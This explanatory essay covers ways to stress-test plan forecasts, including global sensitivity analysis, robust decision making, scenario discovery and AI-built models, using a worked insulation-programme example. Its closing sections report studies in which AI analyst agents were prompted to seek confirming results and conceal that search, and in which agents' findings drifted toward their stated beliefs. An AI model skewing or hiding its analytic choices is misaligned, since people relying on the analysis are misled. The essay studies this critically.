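### What single tests leave unexplored

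Saltelli and Annoni, in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* (2010), used geometry to show how little one-at-a-time tests cover. If the ranges of two entries form the sides of a square, each point in the square represents a combination of their values. Tests that start from the centre and change one entry at a time stay on a cross through the middle. They can reach the midpoint of each side but never a corner, where both entries are extreme.

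All the points the tests can reach lie within the circle that just touches the square's four sides, and this circle fills 78.5% of the square. With three entries, the square becomes a cube and the circle becomes a sphere, which fills 52% of the cube. The share falls to about 16% with five entries and 0.25% with ten. These figures overstate the tests' coverage, because the tests try only a few points along the axes.

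The insulation forecast starts from the adviser's values, which are on the favourable side of the centre of the capacity ranges. This changes the exact shares, but changing one assumption at a time still can't test cases where crews and months are both low.

Saltelli (2016) compared testing ten factors in this way to "total blindness" about what a model does when all of its inputs can vary, which goes too far for a forecast with a known formula. In the insulation example, a reader could add up the losses in the first table. Low crews and low months reduce the forecast by 1,436 and 1,368 homes, and the sum of 2,804 is far more than the margin of 1,576. The true combined loss is 2,599, so the sum is close enough to reveal the failure.

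Adding losses wrongly predicts a failure when low take-up is combined with few crews. If an AI adviser supplies a number without a formula, the reader cannot tell whether adding is reasonable. The geometric argument then applies in full, and the council has to ask for forecasts of the combinations.

### Dividing the uncertainty among the entries

Global sensitivity analysis varies all the entries together. The most common version uses Sobol indices, which divide up the variance of the forecast (its average squared distance from its mean). For a forecast *Y* and an entry *X*ᵢ, the two main indices are:

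- First-order index: Sᵢ = V(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / V(Y)
- Total index: Tᵢ = E[V(Y | all entries except Xᵢ)] / V(Y)

Here E is an average and V is a variance. If the entries are independent, an entry's first-order index is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone fixed that entry. *Learning Global Sensitivity Indices from Observational Data* (2026) explains that an entry's total index is the share that would remain if someone fixed every other entry. The total index includes interactions, in which the joint effect of several entries differs from the sum of their separate effects. Without interactions, the first-order indices add up to 1.

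Capacity in the insulation example is the product of four entries, so the indices are easy to calculate by hand. The calculation assumes that the entries are independent and that every value within an entry's range is equally likely. For each entry, *c*² is the variance divided by the square of the mean. Crews have a mean of 38 and a variance of 8²/12 = 5.33, so *c*² is 5.33/38² = 0.00369. For months, homes and the pass rate, *c*² is 0.00333, 0.00377 and 0.00145.

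Adding 1 to each of these four ratios, multiplying the results and subtracting 1 gives the same ratio for capacity as a whole, 0.01230. The first-order index for crews is 0.00369/0.01230 = 0.30.

| Entry | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Crews | 0.300 | 0.303 |
| Working months | 0.271 | 0.273 |
| Homes per crew per month | 0.307 | 0.309 |
| Pass rate | 0.118 | 0.119 |

The first-order indices add up to 0.996, so interactions account for less than half of one percent of the variance. They are this small because, over such narrow ranges, multiplying the four entries is almost the same as adding their effects, and a low number of crews barely changes the effect of a low number of months. Combinations still matter, though a council could easily misread the result as evidence that they don't. The plan fails because the two losses together exceed the margin, which would also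 happen if the formula only added and subtracted.

Saltelli and colleagues accept one-at-a-time tests for linear models, in which effects add up. Such tests correctly measure how the forecast responds to each assumption. But a reader who checks each result against the target separately, without adding the losses together, could miss a combined shortfall.

### Whether the decision would change

The council has to decide whether to go ahead, so the adviser should also test how the assumptions affect whether the plan reaches 8,000 homes. One way is to score each combination 1 if it reaches that number and 0 if it does not, then calculate the Sobol indices for that score. With the same formula and ranges, the four first-order indices add up to only about 0.7, so interactions account for about 0.3 of the variance in the score, compared with almost none of the variance in the number of homes.

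A related method, Monte Carlo filtering, suits results that either pass or fail. According to Kozlova and Yeomans, the analyst runs many random combinations of inputs, separates the successes from the failures, and compares each input's values in the two groups. In the insulation example, about 46% of combinations fail. The failures have about 37 crews on average, and the successes about 39. Average take-up is the same in both groups, so the council can see that take-up does not affect whether the plan passes.

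*Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of the difference between affecting a forecast and affecting a decision. Switzerland had three possible underground sites for nuclear waste, and one criterion was the probability that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. Some uncertain factors might change that probability considerably without changing which site was best. Others with a smaller effect on the probability might be more likely to change the choice, and those deserve further study.

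They recommend calculating information value, the expected gain from knowing an uncertain factor exactly before making the decision. The analyst finds the best decision for each possible value of the factor, averages the results, and subtracts the expected gain from deciding without the information. Information value is in the same units as the decision's costs and benefits, and it is the most that anyone should pay to study that factor.

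Suppose the insulation programme is worth £2 million to the city if it reaches 8,000 homes and loses £2 million if it does not. With a 54% chance of success, the council would go ahead, for an expected gain of about £145,000. Learning the number of crews first would be worth roughly £320,000, because the council would cancel whenever there were 37 or fewer. Knowing the pass rate would be worth about £170,000. Knowing the take-up would be worth nothing, because no value in its range would change the decision. A firmer commitment from contractors would therefore help the council more than a survey of households.

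These amounts depend on the invented payoffs. They also assume that the council cares only about reaching the target, though in practice 7,900 homes is much better than 5,000. If the payoff rose steadily with every home, it would be better to judge each assumption by how much it changes the forecast number of homes.

Learning a value is also different from controlling it. A contract that guaranteed 40 crews would raise the chance of success to about 74% and would be worth roughly £800,000 before subtracting its cost. Only what people choose to do can be controlled this way. Some things, such as whether the second winter will be harsh, cannot be learned or controlled before the vote. Straub and colleagues suggest averaging over such chance events first, then calculating the value of information only for things that someone could find out.

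### Entries that go wrong together

The calculations so far assume that the entries are independent, so they may understate the chance that several will be low at once. A shortage of installers, for example, would leave the city with fewer crews, delay the contracts, and force contractors to hire beginners who work slowly. If each pair of capacity entries had a correlation of 0.5, the standard deviation of capacity would rise from about 900 homes to about 1,400, and the chance of completing fewer than 7,000 homes would rise from about one in ten to about one in five.

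Correlation between two assumptions can also offset a shortfall in one of them. If the city signs only 34 crews, it may finish the contracts early and have 22 working months, which gives 8,527 homes and meets the target. The register's "depends on" column shows that two entries are linked, but the adviser has to say in which direction.

Sobol indices are straightforward to interpret only when inputs are independent, and Kozlova and Yeomans warn that the standard ways of estimating them cannot handle dependent data, although other methods can. For a short register, it is simpler to name the shared cause of the correlated inputs and test it as a single entry. An installer shortage might mean 37 crews, 19 months and 11 homes per crew. None of these is at the end of its range, but together they give 7,346 homes. A council can also discuss the likelihood of an installer shortage more easily than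 a correlation of 0.5.

### How often published tests fall short

Many researchers still test one input at a time. Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017 in 19 subject areas, all of which mentioned models, uncertainty and sensitivity analysis. Of these, 34% used one-at-a-time sensitivity analysis, 41% used global methods, and the rest had no sensitivity analysis or did not make their method clear. Only 7% used a demonstrably linear model. The abstract says that 42% of the papers failed to explore their inputs properly, which matches the one-at-a-time share in the 2017 preprint but not in the published table.

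More than 70% of the papers in immunology and microbiology used global methods, compared with about 20% in business and management. Papers in medicine and economics often varied all the inputs together to measure the overall uncertainty, then varied them one at a time to explain it.

Kozlova and Yeomans reviewed 131 papers in an area closer to plan forecasts, real options, which is a method for valuing the freedom to delay, expand or abandon an investment. Of these, 66% changed one input at a time, 22% changed two, and only four papers used global sensitivity analysis. Two-thirds of the papers tested between two and five inputs, so most of each model's assumptions probably went untested.

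Both reviews come from researchers who develop or promote global methods, and the preprint acknowledges that its authors could not speak for everyone in the field. The title of the 2019 paper is also stronger than the paper's evidence. A conclusion left unsupported by a weak test may still be right, and the survey did not rerun the models to see how many results would change.

Saltelli and colleagues suggest several reasons why poor practice persists. The effect of changing one input at a time is easy to interpret, few researchers learn the alternatives, and varying many inputs at once is more likely to crash the model, though these crashes help expose errors in the code. They also suggest that analysts may narrow the input ranges until the result looks acceptable, because an honest test may show that a project could make a large loss or a large gain, which its sponsor does not want to hear.

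The insulation adviser could do this without changing the forecast of 9,576. If the adviser raised the low ends slightly, to 36 crews, 19 months, 11 homes and a 90% pass rate, three of the six failing pairs would pass.

### Auditing the question as well as the inputs

Sensitivity analysis can test only the assumptions that somebody has chosen to vary. Sensitivity auditing examines the whole process behind a forecast, including who wanted it and why. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* (2012) proposed a set of rules for models used in public policy, and *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) describes a seven-point version. According to Saltelli and colleagues, the European Commission's guidelines on impact assessment recommend the checklist.

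The first rule is to check whether the mathematics clarifies the issue or merely impresses people. Five entries and a three-line formula are easy to follow. But if four of the five ranges are guesses, a council might reasonably ask what 10,000 simulated outcomes add.

The second rule is to look for assumptions, especially by asking what the analyst "assumed out". The insulation formula, for example, leaves out repairs. If the adviser keeps the same ranges but assumes that crews fix every failed home in half the time a new job takes, two of the six failing pairs pass. Low months with a low pass rate gives 8,037 homes, and low homes per crew with a low pass rate gives 8,205.

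Under another rule, "garbage in, garbage out", the auditor looks for forecasts that seem precise only because the analyst has understated the uncertainty in the inputs. Uncertainty can also be exaggerated. Saltelli and colleagues report that companies facing regulation tend to do this to delay the regulation, while regulators tend to play uncertainty down. An opponent of the insulation programme could widen every range until one entry failed, then call the plan too risky, so an auditor would ask for the evidence behind both ends of each range.

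Auditing also means questioning the goal. The council asked whether the programme would insulate 8,000 homes in 24 months, but not why that was the right test. With a target of 7,000 homes, only one of the ten pairs would fail. With a target of 9,000, the plan would fail all the single tests. A tenants' group might prefer to count the coldest homes, which could take longer to insulate. A programme that met its target by choosing easy houses would fail on that measure. *What do I make of your Latinorum?* recommends opening the model to the people the policy affects, who can contribute their own knowledge. Here, those people would include installers, who know how long a loft takes to insulate, and tenants, who know which homes are damp.

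## Running the plan through many ways of carrying it out

To test whole combinations of entries, the adviser can write a few implementation variants as stories or have a computer run hundreds of them.

### Best, expected and worst

Many advisers write three narrative scenarios, a best, a worst and an expected one. For the invented insulation programme, an adviser could set every entry to the favourable end of its range in the best scenario and to the unfavourable end in the worst. The expected scenario keeps the adviser's own values.

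| Scenario | Take-up | Crews | Working months | Homes per crew per month | Pass rate | Homes completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 45% | 42 | 22 | 13 | 97% | 11,652 |
| Expected | 35% | 40 | 21 | 12 | 95% | 9,576 |
| Worst | 28% | 34 | 18 | 10.5 | 85% | 5,462 |

Unlike these numbers, a story can show the council how an installer shortage might begin. Suppose a neighbouring city starts its own insulation programme and pays installers more. One of the three contractors withdraws, the purchasing office reopens the bidding, and the crews that finally arrive are new to the work. The council can then discuss what the programme manager should do on the day the contractor withdraws. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) points out that contrasting scenarios can also get an organisation to consider futures it would otherwise ignore.

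They add that choosing a few scenarios out of many can look arbitrary or biased. An adviser who wants the programme to go ahead could write a "worst" scenario with 34 crews and every other entry unchanged, which gives 8,140 homes and meets the target. Even if the three scenarios are chosen honestly, none of them covers the range between 5,462 and 9,576 homes, and the verdict changes somewhere within it.

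Detail also makes a story seem more likely than it is. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman described an experiment with professional forecasters. One group judged the chance of a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union, and another judged the chance of a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, which can't be right, because every future with an invasion and a break is also a future with a break. A council could make the same mistake with the story of the neighbouring city. Stories are good for suggesting variants, but the council should judge their likelihood separately.

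### From a few stories to many cases

Robust decision making (RDM) runs a plan through hundreds or thousands of variants to find where it fails, then looks for plans that fail less. Researchers at RAND developed it for what they call deep uncertainty, when the people involved in a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the likelihood of future events. RDM starts from the plan and works back to the assumptions under which it succeeds. Two council members who disagree about the chance of an installer shortage may still agree on what a shortage would do. The usual approach is to predict first and then recommend the best plan for that prediction. According to Lempert and colleagues, this can lead people to argue over the prediction instead of the plan, or to choose a plan that fails when the prediction is wrong.

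The first step is to list the uncertainties, the council's options, the model that connects them to results, and the measures of success. For the insulation programme, the uncertainties are the five entries in the register, the model is the three-line formula, and the measure is the number of homes, with a target of 8,000. The only option so far is the existing plan, plan A. Some items could be either an uncertainty or an option. The number of crews is an uncertainty while the city has only letters from contractors, but it becomes an option if the city can sign binding contracts.

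The second step is to run the cases. A real study would draw values from across each range. To keep this example small enough to check by hand, each entry has only two values, the adviser's own and the low end of the range, which makes 2⁵ = 32 cases. Plan A meets the target in 10 of them. It does so only when no more than one capacity entry is low, as expected from the pairwise tests, and whether or not take-up is low.

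The 69% failure rate depends on how the cases were selected, so it is not the plan's probability of failing. When the sensitivity analysis tested the same plan, changing only the selection of cases by drawing values evenly from the full ranges, about 46% of combinations failed.

### Describing the failures

Nobody on a council will read thousands of cases, so the adviser needs a short description of the ones that fail. Scenario discovery uses an algorithm to find simple conditions that describe the failing cases. A common algorithm is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM), which looks for a "box", a set of limits on separate entries, such as "34 crews or fewer and 18 months or fewer". Analysts judge a box by its density, the percentage of cases in the box that fail, and its coverage, the percentage of all failures that the box contains.

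PRIM begins with a box that holds every case. It tries removing a thin slice from each edge, keeps the removal that leaves the highest density, and repeats until few cases remain. It then puts slices back where that does not lower density. The method is called patient because it removes only thin slices, so one bad early cut does little harm. The analyst looks at the sequence of boxes and picks one that is dense enough to be informative without leaving out too many failures. To find a second box, the analyst sets aside the cases in the first and starts again.

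With only two values per entry, every slice in the insulation example is half the box.

| Box | Cases | Failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 32 | 22 | 69% | 100% |
| 34 crews | 16 | 14 | 88% | 64% |
| 34 crews and 18 months | 8 | 8 | 100% | 36% |

The last box is simple and every case in it fails, but it is easy to misread. Choosing the low value of months, pace or pass rate at the first cut would also have raised density to 88%, so the algorithm could just as well have finished with "10.5 homes per crew and an 85% pass rate". A council that saw only the final box might conclude that crews and contracts were the whole problem, when 14 of the 22 failures lie outside it.

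The full rule is that plan A fails when any two of the four capacity entries are low. No single box can express this, because a box limits each entry separately. Some failures have few crews and a normal pace, while others have normal crews and a slow pace. A box that held every failure would have to allow both values of every entry, so it would contain all 32 original cases. Adding the second box (slow pace and a low pass rate) captures six more failures and raises coverage to 64%. Covering every failure without including any successes takes six boxes, one for each pair.

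Combining the entries before looking for a condition works better here. Plan A fails whenever the four capacity entries together reduce capacity by more than 16.5% from the adviser's figure, and this condition covers all 22 failures. An adviser can easily find it in a three-line formula, but in a model with hundreds of lines, somebody has to guess which entries belong together.

### A second plan and a third

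The next step is to revise the plan to avoid some of the failures. To avoid those in the box with few crews and late contracts, the city could settle the number of crews and sign the contracts before the programme starts. In plan B, the city contracts 36 crews in advance, fewer than the 40 it hoped for, because the contractors charge more to guarantee 21 working months. This fixes the number of crews and working months, but pace, pass rate and take-up remain uncertain.

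Plan B meets the target in only 8 of the 32 cases, those in which both the pace and the pass rate hold up. Plan A meets it in 10, so plan A is more robust by this measure. Other measures favour plan B, including regret, which is the difference between a plan's result and the best result any of the compared plans would have achieved in the same case. If only 34 crews sign up, contracts leave 18 months and the other entries hold, plan A completes 6,977 homes and plan B 8,618, so the regret of having chosen plan A is 1,642 after rounding. If everything goes as the adviser assumed, plan B completes 958 fewer homes than plan A.

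| Measure | Plan A | Plan B | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases that meet the target | 10 | 8 | A |
| Homes in the best case | 9,576 | 8,618 | A |
| Homes in the worst case | 5,462 | 6,747 | B |
| Largest regret | 1,642 | 958 | B |
| Average homes over all cases | 7,263 | 7,627 | B |
| Cases in which it completes more homes than the other plan | 7 | 24 | B |

Which plan comes out ahead therefore depends on the measure. If the city loses a national grant unless it reaches 8,000 homes, the first row is the right measure. If every insulated home is worth roughly the same, the average makes more sense, and a council that fears a very bad result may care most about the worst case. The council should choose the measure before it sees the results, since an adviser who has seen them can choose one to suit either plan.

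Both plans fix the city's actions for the whole 24 months. Plan C is plan A with a review added. After six working months, the city projects the final total from progress so far and, if the projection is below 8,000, hires eight more crews for the remaining months. This cuts the number of failures from 22 to 10 and raises the worst case to 6,319 homes. Most of the improvement comes from cases with two low entries, where the city is behind but can still catch up. However, plan C assumes the city can hire eight more crews when it needs them. In an installer shortage it probably could not, and plan C would then do no better than plan A.

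Adding plan C to the comparison moves plan A ahead of plan B on regret, although neither plan has changed. If 40 crews work for 21 months but both pace and pass rate are low, plan C completes 8,568 homes and plan B only 6,747. This raises plan B's largest regret to 1,821 homes, while plan A's is still 1,642. Because a ranking by regret can depend on which plans are compared, anyone who uses one should ask who chose the plans.

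### How likely the failures are

Counting cases gives each one the same weight, which can make unlikely failures look common. If each capacity entry had an independent one-in-five chance of being low, plan A would miss the target only about 18% of the time, even though it fails in 69% of the cases. This is a serious objection to presenting the count alone. A council has to weigh the failures somehow when it votes, even if nobody knows the probabilities, which is the usual reason given for presenting only the count.

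It can do this without agreeing on exact probabilities. Lempert and colleagues suggest working out what people would have to believe to choose one option over another. Suppose an installer shortage would cause both few crews and late contracts, and that without a shortage the adviser's values for both would hold. Suppose also that a slow pace and a low pass rate each have an independent 10% chance. Let *s* be the chance of a shortage.

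- Plan A succeeds if there is no shortage and pace and pass rate are not both low: (1 − *s*) × 0.99
- Plan B succeeds if neither pace nor pass rate is low: 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Plan B has the better chance of meeting the target if *s* is more than about 18%. Members who put the chance of a shortage at 30% and 60% don't need to settle their disagreement, because both should prefer plan B. But the threshold depends on the other probabilities. If slow pace and a low pass rate each had a 20% chance, the threshold would rise to 33%, and the member who said 30% would switch to plan A.

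### Searching for the nearest failure

A computer can quickly run every combination of five entries. Twenty entries have more than a million combinations even at two values each, and a random sample of a few hundred may miss a rare failure. In a directed search, each result helps choose the next case to run. John Miller proposed this in 1998 as "active nonlinear tests", which use an algorithm to search for the combination of inputs that overturns a model's conclusion. He tried it on World3, a model of global population and resources.

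The simplest version changes one entry slightly, keeps the change if the forecast gets worse, and then tries another change. It can get stuck at a point where no small change makes the forecast worse but a larger one would. A genetic algorithm is less likely to get stuck. It keeps a collection of variants, mixes the entries of the ones that damage the plan most, alters a few values at random, and repeats this over many generations.

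Searching for the failing case closest to the adviser's own values is more useful than searching for the fewest homes. The latter would return the case in which every entry is low, which the council already has in the worst scenario. One way to find the closest failure is to measure what fraction of the way each entry has moved towards its low end, then pick the failing case whose largest move is smallest. For plan A, that case is close to 38 crews, 20 months, 11.5 homes per crew and a 91.5% pass rate, which gives 7,997 homes. Each entry has moved only about a third of the way to its low end, and few council members would call any of those values alarming.

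A search that finds no failure is weaker evidence than one that finds it. The algorithm may have stopped too soon or got stuck.

### A water plan in 200 cases

The Inland Empire Utilities Agency supplies wholesale water to a fast-growing part of Southern California. Its 2005 plan relied on using 75% more groundwater and 600% more recycled water, and did not account for climate change. Lempert and colleagues describe how, in 2007, RAND helped the agency test the plan. The analysts built a computer model and ran 200 cases up to 2030, varying the climate, the price of imported water, the use of water-saving technology, and the agency's success in meeting its groundwater and recycling goals.

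The agency counted the plan as failing if its total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the best estimate. The plan failed in about 120 cases. Of six uncertain factors, three explained the high costs: a fall of at least 10% in rain and snow, a fall of at least 3% in the share that seeps into the region's aquifers, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. As in the insulation example, no single factor was enough. Costs became high only when all three occurred together.

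The analysts then compared the plan with six alternatives. One kept the same early actions but had the agency check the gap between supply and demand every five years and take further action if it grew too large. That change alone cut the failures to about 30. Making every proposed early improvement, without the reviews, would have removed nearly all the failures, but the agency also had to consider how hard the improvements would be. It had no good cost figures, so the analysts ranked the plans by difficulty. The agency chose regular reviews plus some early work on recycling and storing surplus water from wet years, which left 25 failures.

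The large fall from 120 to 30 has the same weakness as plan C, because the simulated agency checks the gap on schedule for decades and always acts when it should. A real agency might postpone an expensive correction until after an election, and the forecast for the adaptive plan depends on the agency not doing so.

A second RAND study shows how one assumption about conduct can reverse a forecast. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. When Congress considered renewing the scheme in 2007, the Congressional Budget Office and the Treasury estimated that it would cost taxpayers money. To fill in what a future Congress would do without the scheme, they assumed it would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack, which many people considered unrealistic. RAND's analysts varied the share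 of these owners' losses that Congress would cover from 0 to 100%, and ran thousands of combinations of 17 factors. That share and the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion in losses mattered most. At almost any share above zero, the scheme saved taxpayers money.

Lempert and colleagues credit RDM with helping the water agency win support for its plan, even among customers who doubted climate change, and with contributing significantly to the insurance debate. These are RAND's accounts of its own work. The agency revised its plan after seeing the results, which is better evidence than a favourable opinion, but it might have done the same after a simpler analysis. Congress renewed the insurance scheme, but it could have done so for many reasons. Neither case compares the results of the decisions with what other methods would have produced, and people who develop RDM have asked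 for much more evaluation.

Few organisations use such methods. Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, report that decision-makers have been slow to adopt them. The researchers surveyed specialists in the field and catalogued 28 resources, such as guides and training games, and 16 software tools. Most of the guidance was introductory and much of it concerned water, while detailed technical instructions were scarce. The researchers think the lack of a catalogue was itself one barrier to adoption. A small city council probably has a more basic problem: it has no model to run.

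### Building a model when none exists

The insulation programme has a formula only because the first adviser wrote one. For most plans, somebody has to turn a few pages of text into a model, and several groups have tried using AI to do this.

Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 Instant a description of a planning problem in ordinary language. They asked it to list the parts of a model, describe the problem from the viewpoint of different people, combine these into one model and write it as a Python program. They used two hypothetical problems, one about a town that pollutes its lake and the other about a wind-power company that bids in an electricity market. For the market problem, they tried a full description and a brief one that left out many details, and ran each version four times.

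The brief description is the closest to a council's plan. Given this description, the AI at first identified none of the ten constants or eight deeply uncertain quantities in the full description. In the run the researchers describe in detail, it also left out the penalty for delivering less power than promised. The researchers needed an average of 4.5 rounds of correction to get a complete specification from the brief description, compared with 0.8 from the full one. They could make those corrections because they had written the full description themselves, but a council has no such description to compare with.

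The programs also contained mistakes. In the lake problem, the AI miscalculated the level of pollution at which the lake collapses and used the wrong random distribution for natural pollution. In the market problem, the program wrongly rejected part of some bids. Pei and colleagues caught these errors with tests, one of which compared the lake program's results with those of a standard published version. A new plan has no standard version to compare against, but simple tests still help. A program for the insulation plan should return zero homes when there are no crews, and raising the pass rate should never lower the total.

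They chose the Instant version partly because the slower Thinking version kept adding components that the description did not mention. Some of those additions might be valuable in a stress test, provided that the AI lists them. An unlisted addition is another undisclosed choice about how to fill a gap in the description, and readers would have to find it in the code.

Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, replaced the experts as well. They had one AI model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five specialists who debated the future of Germany's energy system up to 2050. The simulated panel agreed on 15 factors, such as the strictness of climate policy and the role of hydrogen, with three possible states for each. It then scored, from −3 to +3, how strongly each state of one factor supports or hinders each state of every other.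 Giving all 1,890 scores would exhaust most human panels.

A combination of states is consistent if every factor is in the state that the others support most. Suppose, in the insulation programme, that an installer shortage scores +1 for slow work and −1 for fast work because new crews are inexperienced. Late contracts score −2 for slow work and +2 for fast work because managers push crews to catch up. With both a shortage and late contracts, slow work scores 1 − 2 = −1 and fast work scores −1 + 2 = +1. The method would therefore reject as inconsistent a story that combines a shortage, late contracts and slow crews. If the pressure to catch up were only half as strong, both states would score zero and the method would allow the story, so one doubtful score could keep the council from seeing a possible disaster.

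To allow for such errors, Ross and Ross changed the scores at random and simulated 10,000 possible paths to 2050. This is a reasonable test of small, unrelated mistakes but a poor test of a bias that affects many scores in the same direction, which is a real risk when one model plays all the experts. A determined reader can trace any score to the argument behind it in the panel's transcripts, which run to more than 250,000 words. But Ross and Ross did not compare the results with those of human experts, and their paper has not been peer reviewed.

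Simulating the people who respond to a plan is more ambitious still. In *WhatIf*, Li, Shirado and colleagues (2026) simulated 12,278 people at a university graduation ceremony who have to escape from a tornado or a gunman. The simulation uses a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, to determine where each person wants to go and why, and ordinary software to move them around the stadium. Users can add police, close exits or reword an announcement while the simulation runs, then return to an earlier moment and try something else.

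Five emergency planners tested it, all from one university team that had also helped shape its design. One noticed that people who needed a ramp had to cross the whole stadium to reach it, even with a gunman present. The team had never raised this in its discussion exercises. The finding is convincing because it depends on where the ramp is and hardly at all on how realistically the simulation models people's thinking.

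Their behaviour was less convincing. During the shooting they gathered in orderly groups, because the software made each group agree on a destination before moving. One planner objected that real people would panic, and another found their interview answers too similar. Such similarity would be a serious fault in a simulation of the 30,000 households in the insulation plan. If most of the simulated households reason alike, the range of take-up will be too narrow, and the council will see fewer failures than it should. Li and colleagues present the system as an aid to discussion, not a way of predicting outcomes, and their evidence supports only that use.

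### Cases that nobody runs

Like sensitivity analysis, these methods can vary only what somebody has put into the model. The 32 insulation cases, for example, leave out slow sign-up. If the adviser adds it as a sixth entry, with crews half idle for the first six working months, the number of cases doubles to 64. Plan A meets the target in 2 of the 32 new cases. Plan B meets it in none, because 36 crews working for the equivalent of 18 full months complete at most 7,387 homes. The guarantee protects the city if contractors are late, but if sign-up is slow, the city would be paying them to wait for households.

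Other events are hard to express as an entry. A new mayor could cancel the programme, or inspectors could find that the insulation is a fire risk and order crews to remove it. The adviser could add each as a yes-or-no entry, but would learn nothing from running the model, since the programme obviously fails. In those cases, the council needs to work out what to do next, including whether it can end the contracts early and who pays to make the homes safe.

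## Using many AI forecasters to expose hidden choices

An adviser who never thinks of slow sign-up will not vary it in a model, but another adviser reading the same plan might think of it. A council can therefore give its plan to many forecasters working separately and record where their choices differ. The spread of their forecasts is a rough measure of how much the plan left open. Only large research projects could afford this when every forecaster was a person, but AI agents can now do similar work for a few dollars each.

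### Many teams, one dataset

Researchers first tried this on data analysis. In multiverse analysis, one team runs every defensible combination of analytic choices and reports the spread of results. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) describes many-analyst studies, in which several analysts receive the same data and each follows their own approach. In a 2018 example, Silberzahn and colleagues asked 29 teams whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned players. Twenty teams found statistically significant evidence that they were, and the other nine did not.

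It can be hard to trace such disagreements to particular choices. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022), in *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis*, gave 73 teams the same question about immigration and support for the welfare state. No two teams made the same major decisions or reached the same set of numbers. Breznau and colleagues tried to catalogue every decision, but the catalogued decisions explained less than 2.6% of the variance in the estimates. The teams' expertise and beliefs also explained little.

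### How the request changes the answer

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) replaced the human teams with AI agents. They used the football data, a trial of AI tools for programmers, and a long-running US election survey. Each agent received one dataset, a hypothesis and the exact quantity to estimate, then did the whole analysis alone. The researchers used four models (two of Anthropic's Claude models and two Qwen models) and ran each one with five different prompts, for 4,946 runs in all. One prompt was neutral, one described the hypothesis as implausible and one described it as plausible. The other two told the agent to search for the analysis that most strongly supported the hypothesis, and the more extreme one also told it not to mention this in its report.

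An AI auditor read the full record of each run and approved 67% of the runs. It rejected 21% to 23% of runs under the first three prompts and more than half under the last two. The agents still disagreed after this screening, sometimes on the direction of an effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the most confirmation-seeking prompt than under the most sceptical one, by 34 percentage points on the survey question and 66 on the programming trial. Removing the rejected runs reduced these differences but did not eliminate them.

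Much of the gap came from the explicit instructions to search. Simply calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) found a larger effect from a stated belief alone. They told all their agents to analyse the data rigorously, but gave half a prompt favouring one side of a scientific dispute and half a prompt favouring the other. On the immigration question, the two groups tended to report effects in opposite directions. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of the 160 analyses, and most human reviewers agreed for 31 of the 40 they checked.

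The difference between the studies may come from how much searching the agents did. Each agent in Miao and colleagues' study fitted 100 statistical models over ten rounds and then reported one. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results. The gap between them widened as they saw their results and decided what to try next, and widened again when they chose which model to report. This is another reason for a council to ask for the register before the forecast.

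### What produces the spread

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading records for one large US stock-market fund. The agents estimated yearly trends in six features of the market, such as trading volume. Agents who measured volume in dollars typically found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those who measured it in shares typically found that it fell 4.6% a year. This choice explained 95% of the variance between agents' volume estimates, and agents who made the same choice produced almost identical estimates.

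This looks much more promising than the 2.6% in the human study, but the volume question was the most favourable of the six. On three of the others, no single choice explained more than 21% of the variance. Looking for the decisive choice seems to work best when a question has two distinct meanings, as the one about "volume" does, and less well when many small decisions each contribute a little. Plans contain many words that are ambiguous in this way, such as "insulated".

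Gao and Xiao then tried two ways to get the agents to agree. In the first, AI reviewers commented on each report and the agents revised their work. Although 42% of agents changed what they measured, the spread of answers hardly changed, because as many agents moved away from the typical answer as towards it. In the second, the agents saw the five top-rated reports. The spread within the groups that converged fell by 80% to 99%, but mostly because agents imitated the reports they saw. On volume, 87% of the agents who had counted dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those who had counted shares switched to dollars. In trial runs without strict separation, agents found and copied each other's files. Forecasters on a panel should not see each other's work, and a council should not treat agreement reached after they have seen it as evidence.

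The agents also explored fewer options than people did. In an earlier study, 164 human teams worked on similar questions, and 58% calculated relative changes from one period to the next. None of the 150 agents did this, and all fitted a straight-line trend, perhaps partly because of how the instructions described the task.

The agents' choices varied with the model they used. 87% of the agents using Claude Sonnet measured market efficiency with one statistic, while all of those using Claude Opus chose another. When Gao and Xiao repeated the first stage with 35 agents using OpenAI's models, 34 measured volume in shares, so the spread on volume was less than a sixth as wide. Someone who consulted only those agents would have seen near-agreement and missed the most important choice in the question.

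### Listing the choices before running them

Running 150 agents is wasteful, because most of them rediscover the same few choices. Gao and Xiao therefore designed a procedure in which one agent lists the choices directly and no agent checks its own work. They applied it to published papers whose data and code were available. After an agent had reproduced a paper's main result, the procedure had four steps:

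1. An agent read the paper, data and code, and listed every decision with its possible options. It found between 138 and 266 options per paper.
2. A different agent graded each option as valid, questionable or invalid, chose which combinations to run, and fixed the test of statistical significance. It did all this before anyone had calculated an estimate.
3. Another agent wrote a program that ran the chosen combinations, usually 100 to 250 of them.
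4. A separate agent reviewed the program, and nobody could use the results until its author had fixed every serious error.

The reviews found five errors serious enough to invalidate results and about 40 other major errors. One program labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and that procedure would have produced plausible but wrong numbers.

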